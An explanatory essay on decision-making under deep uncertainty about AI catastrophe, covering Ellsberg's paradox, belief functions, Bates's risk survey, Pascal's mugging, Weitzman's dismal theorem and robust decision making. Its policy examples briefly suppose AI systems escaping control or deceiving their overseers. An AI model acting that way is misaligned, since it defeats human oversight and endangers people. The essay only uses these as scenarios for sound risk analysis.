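Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices in which people treat a known 50% chance differently from a 50% that reflects ignorance. In one example, two urns each contain 100 red and black balls. The first has 50 of each colour, and the second has an unknown mix. A player picks an urn and a colour, draws a ball, and wins a prize if the colour matches. Most people would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and the same is true for black. But if they think red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, they should think black has more than a 50% chance there.

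A second example uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. All four bets pay the same prize.

| Bet | Red drawn | Black drawn | Yellow drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wins | loses | loses |
| B | loses | wins | loses |
| C | wins | loses | wins |
| D | loses | wins | wins |

Most people prefer A to B, and D to C. Let r, b and y be the probabilities they give to the three colours. If they prefer A to B because they think A is more likely to win, then r > b. If they prefer D to C for the same reason, then b + y > r + y, so b > r. No probabilities satisfy both conditions.

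These choices break an axiom proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage, who had shown that anyone whose choices obey a certain set of axioms acts as if they had probabilities and maximised their expected benefit. Under this axiom, people should ignore any outcome in which both options pay the same. If the ball is yellow, A and B both lose and C and D both win, so someone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. When Ellsberg put his examples to leading theorists and gave them time to reconsider, the economist Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms, but Savage broke them and stood by his choices.

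Ellsberg thought such choices could be reasonable. He suggested that people work out what a bet is worth on their best estimate of the urn's contents, and also what it is worth on the least favourable contents possible. They then take an average:

value = ρ × (best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst case),

where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the more they trust their estimate. Suppose the prize is $90, the best estimate is 30 balls of each colour, and ρ is one half. Bet A is worth $30 and B only $15, because there may be no black balls. D is worth $60 and C $45. The rule therefore produces the common choices.

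### The Bayesian answer

Bayesians reply that the common choices are mistakes. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who was himself tempted by those choices, pointed out that a player can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in the unknown urn. If a share x of the balls is red, the chance of winning is ½x + ½(1 − x), which is one half whatever x is. Paying extra to use the known urn therefore doesn't improve the player's chance of winning.

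Avoiding the unknown urn can also lead a player into a sure loss. Suppose she values two tickets on that urn at $40 each, one paying $100 if the ball is red and the other paying $100 if it is black. Together the tickets are sure to pay $100, but she would sell them one at a time for a total of $80. A defender of avoiding the urn can answer that she should value the tickets as a pair, because one pays whenever the other doesn't.

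Raiffa's coin removes the uncertainty only because the player can bet on either colour. A government can't remove the uncertainty about a possible AI catastrophe this way, because if it tossed a coin to decide whether to take a precaution, its expected losses would still depend on the unknown risk.

Bayesians can represent lack of evidence by how far a probability would move if evidence arrived. Suppose a player draws a red ball from each urn and puts it back. Her probability of red on the next draw stays at 50% for the urn she knows is half red. For the unknown urn, it rises to about 67% if she began by thinking every mixture equally likely. This difference doesn't matter for a single bet, but it does if she can pay to see a few draws first. Likewise, a forecaster who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance could add how far particular findings would change her estimate, which can't be inferred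 from the 10% alone.

### Sets of probabilities

Some theorists would replace the single number with the set of all probabilities that the evidence allows. In Ellsberg's 90-ball urn, red has a probability of exactly one third, but black could have any probability from zero to two thirds.

Ranges like this can inform a decision. Suppose someone thinks transformative AI has a 50 to 90% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 2 to 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then between 1% (0.5 × 0.02) and 18% (0.9 × 0.2). If a precaution is worth taking at any risk above 0.5%, it is worth taking across the whole range. If the threshold is 5%, the answer depends on where in the range the risk falls. The person then needs a further rule, such as Ellsberg's, and has to choose how much weight to give the worst case.

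Choosing the ends of the range also takes judgement. A forecaster who can't justify an estimate of 10% over one of 5% may find it just as hard to justify an upper limit of 18% over one of 25%.

A stranger problem is that new evidence can widen the range, which statisticians call dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from the unknown urn, and hides both. An honest assistant looks and reports that they "match", which means either heads and red or tails and black. If a share x of the balls is red, the chance of a match is ½x + ½(1 − x), or one half. The chance of heads given a match is therefore

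½x / ½ = x.

Since x could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads has gone from exactly 50% to anywhere from 0 to 100%. The same happens if the assistant reports that they don't match, because the probability of heads is then 1 − x. So a person who uses sets knows in advance that either report will leave her with a wider range.

This can make ignorance look better than knowledge. A cautious player who values bets at the lowest probability in her range would value a $100 bet on heads at $50 before the report and $0 after it, so she might pay the assistant not to give it. A Bayesian who gives red a 50% chance would still give heads 50% after the report and would have no reason to refuse it.

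Defenders of sets accept the result. They think the wider range describes the new situation correctly, because the report has linked the coin to an urn whose contents nobody knows. This is a reasonable defence of the range as a description, but the player still has to decide whether to hear the report. Something similar could happen with AI if a new argument made the answer to a well-understood question depend on a poorly understood one.

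At the other extreme, the range may never narrow. Suppose someone initially allows every probability of catastrophe strictly between 0 and 1, then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. The evidence raises a probability of one in a million to about one in 100,000. But the range also included one in a billion, one in a trillion and so on, so its lower end is still practically zero. To learn anything, she has to rule out some probabilities before she has evidence against them.

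### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends a different tool for AI risk, belief functions. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed them in the 1960s and 1970s. Belief functions give each claim two numbers. Belief is the strength of the evidence for the claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

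In the die example, a person has seen one face with a star and two blank faces, but not the other three. The Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one face is known to have one. The Plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen faces might also have stars. Lohn gives the probability as 1/3, because one of the three seen faces has a star. This requires assuming that the unseen faces resemble the seen ones. Someone who gave each unseen face an even chance of having a star would get 2.5/6, or about 42%.

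Belief in a claim and Belief in its opposite need not add up to 1. Suppose a jury thinks a witness is 80% reliable, and she accuses the colonel. The jury then has a Belief of 0.8 that he is guilty. The other 0.2 is the chance that she is unreliable, which isn't evidence that he is innocent.

For AI, Lohn would have each expert give three numbers that add up to 1:

[certainty of catastrophe C, certainty of no catastrophe N, ignorance I].

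In the triplet [C, N, I], C is the support for catastrophe, N is the support against it, and I is ignorance. Belief in catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I. The die's triplet for a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. An expert who says "20%" might mean [0.2, 0.8, 0], where the only uncertainty is chance, or [0.2, 0, 0.8], where there is no evidence against catastrophe. An analyst who trusts an expert only 30% can multiply C and N by 0.3 and add the weight removed from them to I, which turns [0.2, 0.8, 0] into [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

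### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert gives [0.15, 0.85, 0] and another gives [0.2, 0.8, 0]. To combine them, an analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

- Both indicate catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- Both indicate no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and divides the other numbers by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. The choice of rule matters less than how the analyst reads the experts' original statements of 15% and 20%.

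| Reading of the rest of each expert's 100% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |

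Dempster's rule can combine expert estimates of 15% and 20% for the chance of catastrophe into about 4%, which is lower than either. In that case it gives the same answer as Bayes' rule with even starting odds, and compared with even odds, both experts have found evidence against catastrophe. If both had started from a shared estimate of 10% and each had then found independent evidence that raised it, Bayes' rule would combine their findings to give about 28%. The result therefore depends on a starting point that neither expert has stated.

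Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is rarely true of people who argue about AI from the same papers. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling. The analyst multiplies the matching parts of the two triplets, takes the square root of each product and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the experts who are 30% reliable, this gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], a compromise between them instead of a stronger conclusion than either reached.

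### A 250-fold disagreement

The sceptics and worried experts who gave AI catastrophe a 0.1% and a 25% chance differed by a factor of 250. Lohn shows that they could nevertheless have the same Belief in it. He converts a triplet into a probability with the formula

p = C / (C + N).

The sceptics might hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], which gives 0.001, and the worried group might hold [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which gives 0.25. Both groups would then see equally little evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. Lohn offers these triplets as a mathematical possibility but doubts that they describe the two groups, whose stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ.

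The formula leaves out I, so very different states of knowledge can give the same probability. [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 25%, although the first expert claims to know everything relevant except how chance will turn out, and the second admits to knowing almost nothing. If the second expert split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the probability would be 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%.

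Lohn's explanation is that, from a Bayesian point of view, ignorance amounts to starting at 50%. But if an analyst writes even odds as [0.5, 0.5, 0] and combines them with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] by Dempster's rule, the result is still about 50%. The formula gives 25% because it treats a three-to-one balance of evidence as equally informative however much evidence there is.

If experts split their ignorance equally, the two groups could still have equal Belief despite the 250-fold gap, but their triplets would have to differ from Lohn's. The sceptics would need something like [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] and the worried group [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499]. The sceptics would then claim almost no ignorance, whereas in Lohn's version they are half ignorant. A probability alone doesn't show which triplet an expert has in mind, so researchers would have to ask.

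### Paradoxes and limits

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that Dempster's rule can give a bizarre answer when experts conflict. Suppose one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour, while another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both allow, so Dempster's rule discards everything else and treats the tumour as certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 0.0001 and counts the rest as ignorance.

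A defender of Dempster's rule can blame the paradox on the doctors, who each gave the other's main diagnosis no chance. If both were right to do so, only a tumour would be left. Suppose instead that each doctor takes 1 percentage point from their main diagnosis and assigns it to ignorance. Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion 49% each and the tumour 1.5%. This small change removes the paradox, but it also shows how sensitive the rule is to tiny numbers when experts disagree sharply, as they do about AI.

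Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, argued in 1990 that Belief measures how probable it is that the evidence proves a claim, not how probable the claim is. He thought people could not base rational decisions on it. In the die example, a ticket that pays $6 for a star is worth $1 if the buyer goes by Belief and $4 if she goes by Plausibility, and she can't determine from either number what to pay. Pearl did consider belief functions a rich language for describing evidence, and Lohn quotes him saying so.

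Lohn concedes that the rules for combining experts' judgments can give strange and varied results, and that no rule is always best. He also accepts that experts asked for Belief and Plausibility would still be trying to quantify what nobody can know. They might do worse than with probabilities, which they have more practice estimating, or better if it is easier to judge a person's reliability than the truth of their claim. He mainly wants to communicate risk more clearly, not measure it more accurately.

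Triplets are also hard to grade. An expert who claims 99.8% ignorance about every question will never be far wrong, because almost any outcome fits. A Brier score penalises a forecaster who always says 50% when others can do better, and an analyst grading triplets would need a similar penalty to stop experts from overstating their ignorance.

Lohn's practical proposal doesn't depend on the mathematics. He wants policymakers to keep asking for the probability of a catastrophe, and also to ask how strong the evidence is on each side. An official who hears "25%, with almost no evidence either way" can look for more evidence before acting, while one who hears "25%, and we have studied this thoroughly" has less reason to wait.

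### Reporting the whole distribution

A forecaster can also use probability but report a range of possible risks, with a weight for each. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by Bates, a health economist, shows how much a single figure can leave out. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps to catastrophe, adapted from an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Respondents assumed that artificial general intelligence had been invented, and judged each later step as if the earlier ones had happened.

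| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

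These averages multiply to 18.7%. Bates had averaged the answers as odds, and ordinary averages of the same answers multiply to about 9.7%. Respondents disagreed widely about some steps, so Bates ran a simulation that picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers and repeated this 5,000 times. About 51% of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean, again calculated from odds, was 1.6%.

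The results are lopsided because one low answer can make the whole product small, however high the others are. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each has either a 10% or a 90% chance, with both values equally likely. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median is 9%, but the 81% case raises the mean to 25%.

Someone who uses expected loss to decide whether to take a precaution needs the mean risk. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the chance of catastrophe is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 9%. Bates's simulation therefore doesn't show that people should act as if the risk were 1.6%. The mean risk across its runs was about 9.7%, the same as the product of the ordinary averages.

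The distribution is more useful for deciding what to find out. Suppose a precaution is worth taking at any risk above 5%. A government that puts the risk at 25% should take it. But if the government could first learn whether the risk was really 1% or 49%, it would have an even chance of finding that the precaution wasn't worth taking. If it already knew that the risk was exactly 25%, it would gain nothing from such research. Bates therefore wants funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, especially by studying whether people could contain a misbehaving AI.

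The calculation treats the steps as independent, which *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* acknowledges is a weakness. In the two-step example, suppose both steps have a 10% chance or both have a 90% chance, perhaps because both depend on how capable the AI is. The possible products are then 1% and 81%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%. When Bates kept each respondent's six answers together, the typical value rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. But this allows only for people who are generally optimistic or pessimistic, so it wouldn't detect a common cause that all the respondents had overlooked.

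A few very low answers also had a large effect. When Bates removed the lowest tenth of the estimates, the typical value rose to about 7%. The simulation covers a single chain of events, so it leaves out other routes to catastrophe.

Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, but the simulation measures how much 42 people disagreed. It would have produced the same distribution whether each person had been completely certain or very unsure. It also combines one person's optimism about the second step with another's pessimism about the fifth, which produces views that perhaps nobody in the survey holds.

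Lohn objects that a distribution imposes a structure that analysts can rarely justify. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a risk lies between one in a million and 10%. She could treat every value in that range as equally likely, which gives a mean of 5% and a 90% chance that the risk is above 1%. Or she could treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, which gives a mean of 0.9% and only a 20% chance that it is above 1%. Her evidence doesn't favour either choice, so readers need to know which one she made.

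## How to weigh unlikely extreme outcomes in a decision

A government has to choose a policy however forecasters express their ignorance. Suppose it can let AI developers proceed as they like, let them proceed with safeguards, or delay the most advanced systems for some years. Suppose also that three futures are possible. In the easy future, people control advanced AI without special effort. In the hard future, they need safeguards, and the safeguards work. In the runaway future, AI systems escape control, and safeguards or a delay can only limit the damage. The table gives invented payoffs in arbitrary units.

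| Policy | Easy future | Hard future | Runaway future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −50 | −1,000 |
| Proceed with safeguards | 80 | 40 | −100 |
| Delay | 10 | 10 | −20 |

A government that looked only at the worst outcome of each policy would choose delay, since losing 20 is better than losing 100 or 1,000. This rule, called maximin, needs no probabilities. But the government would still choose delay even if the runaway future had a one-in-a-trillion chance and the easy future offered enormous benefits.

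### Expected value

The usual alternative is to multiply each payoff by its probability and add the results. If the easy future has a 90% chance, the hard one 9% and the runaway one 1%, proceeding is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.09 × 50 − 0.01 × 1,000, or 75.5. Safeguards are worth 74.6 and delay 9.7, so proceeding is narrowly the best option. Safeguards become the best option if the runaway future's chance rises above about 1.1% and the easy future's chance falls by the same amount. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate for human extinction from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, so the two groups could support different policies when the options' expected payoffs are close.

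A very unlikely outcome can also determine the decision if its losses are vast. If the runaway future has a one-in-a-million probability but losses a million times larger than those in the ordinary future, the two contribute about equally to the expected loss.

| Policy | From the easy and hard futures | From the runaway future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 86.5 | −1,000 | −913.5 |
| Proceed with safeguards | 76.4 | −100 | −23.6 |
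| Delay | 10 | −20 | −10 |

Delay now wins, although it has only a one-in-a-million chance of turning out to be the best choice. If the probability were one in a billion, proceeding would win again, with 85.5. No forecasting record could show which probability was right.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* warns against letting unlikely extreme outcomes dominate a decision. Some people consider extinction extraordinarily bad because it would prevent the lives of everyone who might ever be born. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this view would always make extinction risk everyone's top priority. They compare it with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. They have a similar worry about calculations that count only people alive today. A 1% chance of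 killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which could seem to justify stopping AI development. However, 1% isn't a tiny probability, and people routinely insure against less likely events. Narayanan and Kapoor's real objection to acting on the 1% figure is that nobody has good evidence for it.

### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows that a finite reward can cause the same trouble that critics of Pascal's wager often blame on its infinite reward. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to give him a larger sum the next day. Pascal puts the chance of the mugger keeping such a promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal replies that the mugger is much less likely to deliver so much money.

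The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can give Pascal extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is therefore 100 happy days in exchange for a wallet worth one. He hands it over because he values every extra happy day as much as the last, without limit.

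Pascal could refuse if there were a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. If no reward could be worth more than a million happy days, the mugger's offer would be worth a ten-billionth of a day. But someone who accepts such a limit stops caring about differences beyond it. In the policy example, suppose no loss can count for more than 10,000 units. Safeguards that cut the loss in the runaway future from a billion units to 100 million would be worthless there, because both losses count as 10,000.

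Another reply is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. This also defeats the mugger, but the result depends on how finely an analyst divides the possibilities. If the threshold is one in 1,000, a 1% risk of catastrophe counts when she treats it as a single danger but is ignored when she splits it into 100 separate routes, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance. Someone who ignores small risks one at a time can also end up taking a large risk overall. And if the safety argument behind a one-in-a-billion estimate is flawed, an analyst may dismiss a risk that is actually far higher.

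Pascal's first answer, that larger promises are less credible, works if the probability falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows. He might also reason that some other stranger is just as likely to reward him for keeping his wallet. But he needs a reason to believe that the probabilities fall that fast or balance that exactly. With stakes this large, an imbalance of one in 10 quadrillion would restore the mugger's argument. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) considers how much it would help Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value.

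*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows that the problem can arise without magic, by rebuilding the story from plausible claims about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. Someone who supports a delay because they put the risk from AI at 5% is not in Pascal's position, but someone who puts it at one in a trillion, and supports a delay because trillions of future lives are at stake, is much closer to it.

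### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The mugging involves one absurdly large promise, but Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, derived an unlimited expected loss from assumptions that economists commonly use. His argument is about fat tails, meaning probabilities that shrink only slowly as outcomes get more extreme. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, compare wealth, which has a fat tail, with body weight, which has a thin one. One person can be richer than the poorest two billion people combined, but nobody weighs more than ten average adults.

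Weitzman's argument has five steps:

1. Let C be future consumption as a share of today's, after any damage, and let Y be its natural logarithm. If Y follows a normal bell curve whose spread is known, severe collapses are so rare that the expected loss is finite.
2. In practice, nobody knows the spread. Researchers have to estimate it from limited data, which include few extreme events or none.
3. A forecaster should therefore average over many bell curves, some narrower and some wider. The wide ones make extreme outcomes much more likely, and the average is a Student t distribution, which has a fat tail.
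4. People suffer more from each further cut in consumption. Economists often represent well-being as C^(1 − α)/(1 − α), where α measures aversion to risk. With α = 2, Weitzman's preferred value, this is −1/C. It is −1 today, −10 if consumption falls to a tenth and −100 if it falls to a hundredth, and it has no lower limit.
5. Further into the tail, the harm grows exponentially, while the probability shrinks only as a power. The harm always wins in the end, so the expected loss is infinite.

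The third step has a large effect even for moderately extreme outcomes. The chance of exceeding 4 is about 0.00003 under a standard normal distribution. Under a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which corresponds to very little data, it is about 0.014, more than 400 times higher. Doubling the threshold to 8 reduces the normal probability by a factor of about 50 billion, but the Student t probability by a factor of only seven.

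The last step is to compare how fast the harm grows with how fast its probability density falls. If the fall in Y increases from 10 to 20, the harm becomes about 22,000 times larger, but the density of the same Student t distribution becomes only about 15 times smaller. Under the normal distribution, the density would become about 10⁶⁵ times smaller, which is why the expected loss is finite when the spread is known. More data bring the middle of the Student t distribution closer to the normal distribution, but its tail stays thick with any finite amount of data.

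Weitzman thought society should pay only a finite amount to avoid climate change. He kept the amount finite by setting a lowest possible level of consumption, based on how much people would give up to reduce the risk of civilisation ending. The amount then depends heavily on the value of civilisation, which nobody knows. If civilisation is worth 1,000 times yearly consumption, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of its end. If it is worth 100 times, the same formula gives about 33%.

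Weitzman's critics could fairly call such numbers absurd, but he replied that other ways of removing the infinity, such as ignoring the far tail, are just as arbitrary. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details. The main idea does not depend on the infinity. If people know little about how bad things could get, the worst outcomes may deserve more weight than the middle of the range, where most of the data are.

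### When the theorem holds

Nordhaus (2011) replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, one of which is that people regard near-zero consumption as infinitely bad. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives the example of a killer asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's formula for well-being, they should pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus found this unrealistic and suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad, but not infinitely bad.

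The tail must also be fat enough. In Nordhaus's simpler model, the probability density of consumption falling to a share c of its normal level shrinks in proportion to c^k as c approaches zero. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then infinite only if α is at least 1 + k. Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got values from about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on which declines he included. He calculated that if k is 3, α must be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

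The margin is probably smaller than that. Nordhaus measured the exponent for how quickly the chance of a decline beyond a given size shrinks as that size grows. This exponent is one higher than the exponent of the density, so an estimate of 3 means α need only be 3. He found 2.36, give or take 0.75, for the most extreme declines, which isn't clearly above Weitzman's value of 2.

A larger difference is that Nordhaus assumes a power law for consumption itself, while Weitzman's argument produces a power law for the logarithm of consumption, which makes near-total collapse much more likely. We can't tell from past national disasters which is right for a global catastrophe. Countries that lost half their output in a war could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid, but a global catastrophe would leave no unaffected countries to help.

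Nordhaus's most practical suggestion is to check whether rarer events change the decision. Suppose officials plan for earthquakes that happen once in a century and ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They can repeat the analysis for earthquakes that happen once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years and so on. If the best distance hardly changes, they can ignore the rarest earthquakes. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, no policy is best, because the answer depends on the rarest earthquake they include.

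Nordhaus also noticed that a terrible outcome is irrelevant to a decision if no available policy affects it. If the runaway future caused a loss of a billion units under all three policies, that loss would cancel out, and a government could choose by comparing the policies in the other two futures. The size of the danger therefore matters less than how much each policy would reduce it.

Both economists mention dangers from machines in passing. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible disasters comparable to climate change, and Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement". Weitzman considered climate change the most worrying. From climate scientists' published estimates of extreme warming, he put the chance that warming would eventually exceed 20°C at roughly 1%, though he called such figures "wildly uncertain". AI researchers have no physical model from which to calculate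 even a rough probability of extreme outcomes.

### Precaution and repeated risks

Taleb and colleagues reject weighing costs against benefits when the harm could be ruin, which they define as harm nobody can recover from. They would apply the precautionary principle only if such harm could also spread through a whole system, as with human extinction. In those cases, they would require people who propose an activity to show with near certainty that it is safe. For local and reversible harm, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

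They argue that people who accept a small risk of ruin once have the same reason to accept it again. If each exposure has an independent probability p of ruin, the chance of ruin in n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each exposure carries an independent one-in-10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin over 10,000 exposures is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. This chance approaches 100% as the number of exposures grows.

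This assumes that the risk stays the same each time. If developers learned enough from each generation of AI to halve the risk from the next, an initial risk of one in 10,000 would never add up to more than two in 10,000. If the danger grew faster than developers learned to control it, the total would rise faster than the formula implies. The argument is a good reason to consider the whole series of future AI systems instead of judging each release separately, but it doesn't show that disaster is inevitable.

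Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so no benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. If the loss in the policy table's runaway future were infinite, all three policies would have an expected value of minus infinity, and a government would have no reason to prefer delay unless delay removed the risk completely.

Deciding which activities threaten ruin also takes judgement. Taleb and colleagues wanted severe limits on genetically modified organisms, which they thought could cause global harm, but considered the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited. Weitzman was much less worried about modified crops. He argued that countless genetic mutations have already occurred in nature, and that plants bred for human purposes are unlikely to outcompete wild ones.

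Sunstein (2003) objected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids risky options forbids all of them. Delaying AI could let people die of diseases it would have helped to cure, or let a less careful developer take the lead. If a rival's recklessness raised the loss under delay in the runaway future from 20 to 1,000, the maximin rule would favour safeguards, whose worst outcome is a loss of 100.

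Taleb and colleagues can answer that lost benefits are not ruin, and that few decisions involve a risk of ruin on both sides. This is a good reply for many technologies, but it is weaker for AI, because some people think that advanced AI would protect humanity from other catastrophes, or that restricting it would increase the risk of extinction. Sunstein accepts that spending money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster makes sense, but he objects to considering only one of the disasters.

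### Choosing without agreed probabilities

The robust decision making that Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND starts from the policies and not from a forecast. An analysis goes roughly as follows:

1. The people involved list the available policies, the uncertain factors and the results they care about.
2. Analysts combine different values of the uncertain factors into many possible futures, often thousands, without saying how likely each one is.
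3. A computer model estimates how each policy would do in each future.
4. Analysts look for the conditions under which a promising policy fails.
5. They revise the policy to cope with those conditions, often by adding a warning sign that would trigger a change of course, and test it again.

People who disagree about probabilities can work through these steps together. A sceptic and a worried expert might agree that safeguards would fail if AI systems could hide their intentions, even if the expert thinks such an ability is a hundred times more likely than the sceptic does. They could then look for others that would still work. They need to discuss probabilities only if no policy does well enough in every scenario, and then only the probabilities of the conditions that determine which of the remaining options is better.

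Analysts often compare policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would do in that future. Under the minimax regret rule, they choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Policy | Easy future | Hard future | Runaway future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 90 | 980 | 980 |
| Proceed with safeguards | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
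| Delay | 90 | 30 | 0 | 90 |

Safeguards are the best choice under this rule. Unlike maximin, the rule counts the benefits that delay would lose in the easy future. It also does not require the sets of probabilities that some theorists use to express ignorance.

However, the choice of futures can determine the result. Suppose a worried expert adds a future in which AI systems deceive their overseers, with payoffs of −1,000 for proceeding, −950 for safeguards and −20 for delay. The largest regret for safeguards rises to 930, and delay wins. A sceptic might then add a future in which a reckless rival overtakes anyone who waits, with payoffs of 50, 40 and −1,000 in the same order. The largest regret for delay is now 1,050, so safeguards win again. Any future that is included can decide the result, however unlikely it is, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it zero probability.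 People who couldn't agree on probabilities may therefore have the same disagreement about which futures to include.

Adding a policy that nobody using minimax regret would choose can also change which policy they do choose. Suppose someone adds a permanent ban to the original table, with payoffs of −50, −50 and 0. The ban's largest regret is 150, so they would not choose it. But it raises the best payoff in the runaway future from −20 to 0, which raises the largest regret for safeguards from 80 to 100. The largest regret for delay is still 90, so they would now choose delay instead of safeguards.

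### The value of waiting

A government may also be able to learn which future it faces before it commits to a policy. Suppose it could find out during a short pause that lowers the value of every outcome by 10 units. With the original probabilities, choosing the best policy for each future would have an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.09 × 40 − 0.01 × 20, or 93.4. Subtracting 10 for the pause leaves 83.4, compared with 75.5 for proceeding at once. Pausing would be better than proceeding as long as it lowered the value by less than 17.9 units.

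The value of waiting comes from avoiding a step that nobody can undo. If the government could easily stop AI systems once they caused trouble, it could proceed and learn along the way. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies, so it has a reason to wait that it wouldn't have before a reversible trial.

If researchers learned nothing during the pause, it would only reduce the 75.5 in the example to 65.5. They may be able to study control methods on existing systems, but some dangers may appear only in systems that nobody has built yet, and a complete halt would prevent researchers from learning about those. They could learn more by taking small, reversible steps, as biologists did when they gradually relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA.

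Restrictions can be hard to reverse as well. Weitzman noted that greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, but also that money spent on clean energy can't be recovered if some of it later proves unnecessary. A country that stops AI research may lose researchers who don't return. Anyone arguing for waiting has to compare both kinds of irreversible loss.

### Applying the rules to AI

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* favors measures that would help even if the risk were negligible, an approach close to robust decision making. The safeguards in the policy table would fail this test because they make the easy future 20 units worse. Better computer security might pass, since it also protects people from ordinary criminals.

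Such measures can win broad support, but the test rejects any measure that does worse in the easy future, however much it would help in the runaway one. Suppose better security raises the payoff for proceeding to 102 in the easy future and reduces the runaway loss from 1,000 to 900. Better security passes the test, but safeguards still have a higher expected value if the chance of the runaway future is above about 1.5%. A government that adopted only no-regret measures would be assuming that the risk is low.

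In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply robust decision making to government preparations and criticise registers that rank dangers by likelihood and impact. Britain's national security risk assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year. It therefore discards small probabilities, as some philosophers recommend in Pascal's case. Ranking also failed for a danger that officials took seriously. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

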